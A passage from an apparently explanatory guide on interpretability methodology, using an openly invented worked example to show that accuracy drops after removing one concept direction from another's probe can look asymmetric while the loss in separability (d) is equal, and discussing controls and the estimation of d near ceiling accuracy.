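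7. **Add random controls.** Remove random directions with similar variance, and then the directions of several unrelated concepts. The losses from removing A and B should be clearly larger.

### An asymmetry that disappears

In an invented example, a network has 1,000 dimensions and noise of variance 1 in every direction. The mean difference has length 6 for concept A and length 2 for concept B, and the cosine between the two is 0.6. Because the noise is equal in every direction, frozen and refitted probes give the same results.

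| | A, after removing B | B, after removing A |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before | 99.9% | 84.1% |
| Accuracy after | 99.2% | 78.8% |
| Loss in percentage points | 0.7 | 5.3 |
| Share of above-chance accuracy lost | 1.4% | 15.6% |
| d before | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| d after | 4.8 | 1.6 |
| Share of d lost | 20% | 20% |

B's accuracy falls by almost eight times as many points as A's. Removing a random direction would lower B's accuracy by only about 0.01 points, too little to explain the difference. Dividing each loss by the classifier's starting accuracy above chance makes the difference look even larger, because this adjusts for how far each classifier started above chance but not for how close A was to 100%. Measured in d, the two losses are equal, so the apparent asymmetry comes only from A's higher starting accuracy.

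The correction requires a good estimate of d, which is hard to get from accuracy near 100%. With 2,000 test examples, A's probe would make 2.7 errors on average before the removal, but a particular test could easily include from one to six. One error implies a d of 6.6 and six errors imply 5.5, so the estimated loss after removing B could range from about 12% to 27%. Calculating d from the scores instead, as in step 5, gives it to within about 0.1 for the same 2,000 examples.

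Suppose instead that B had lost 20% of its d and A only 5%, with a similar gap in all ten repeats. The accuracy ceiling could not explain this. If only the frozen probes showed the gap, uneven noise could be the cause, as in the worked model. But that model predicts equal losses, however uneven the noise is, when the probes are refitted, the labels are balanced and one mean difference is removed each time. A gap under those conditions would mean that one of the model's assumptions fails in this network. For example, activations might vary more among texts with A than among texts without it.
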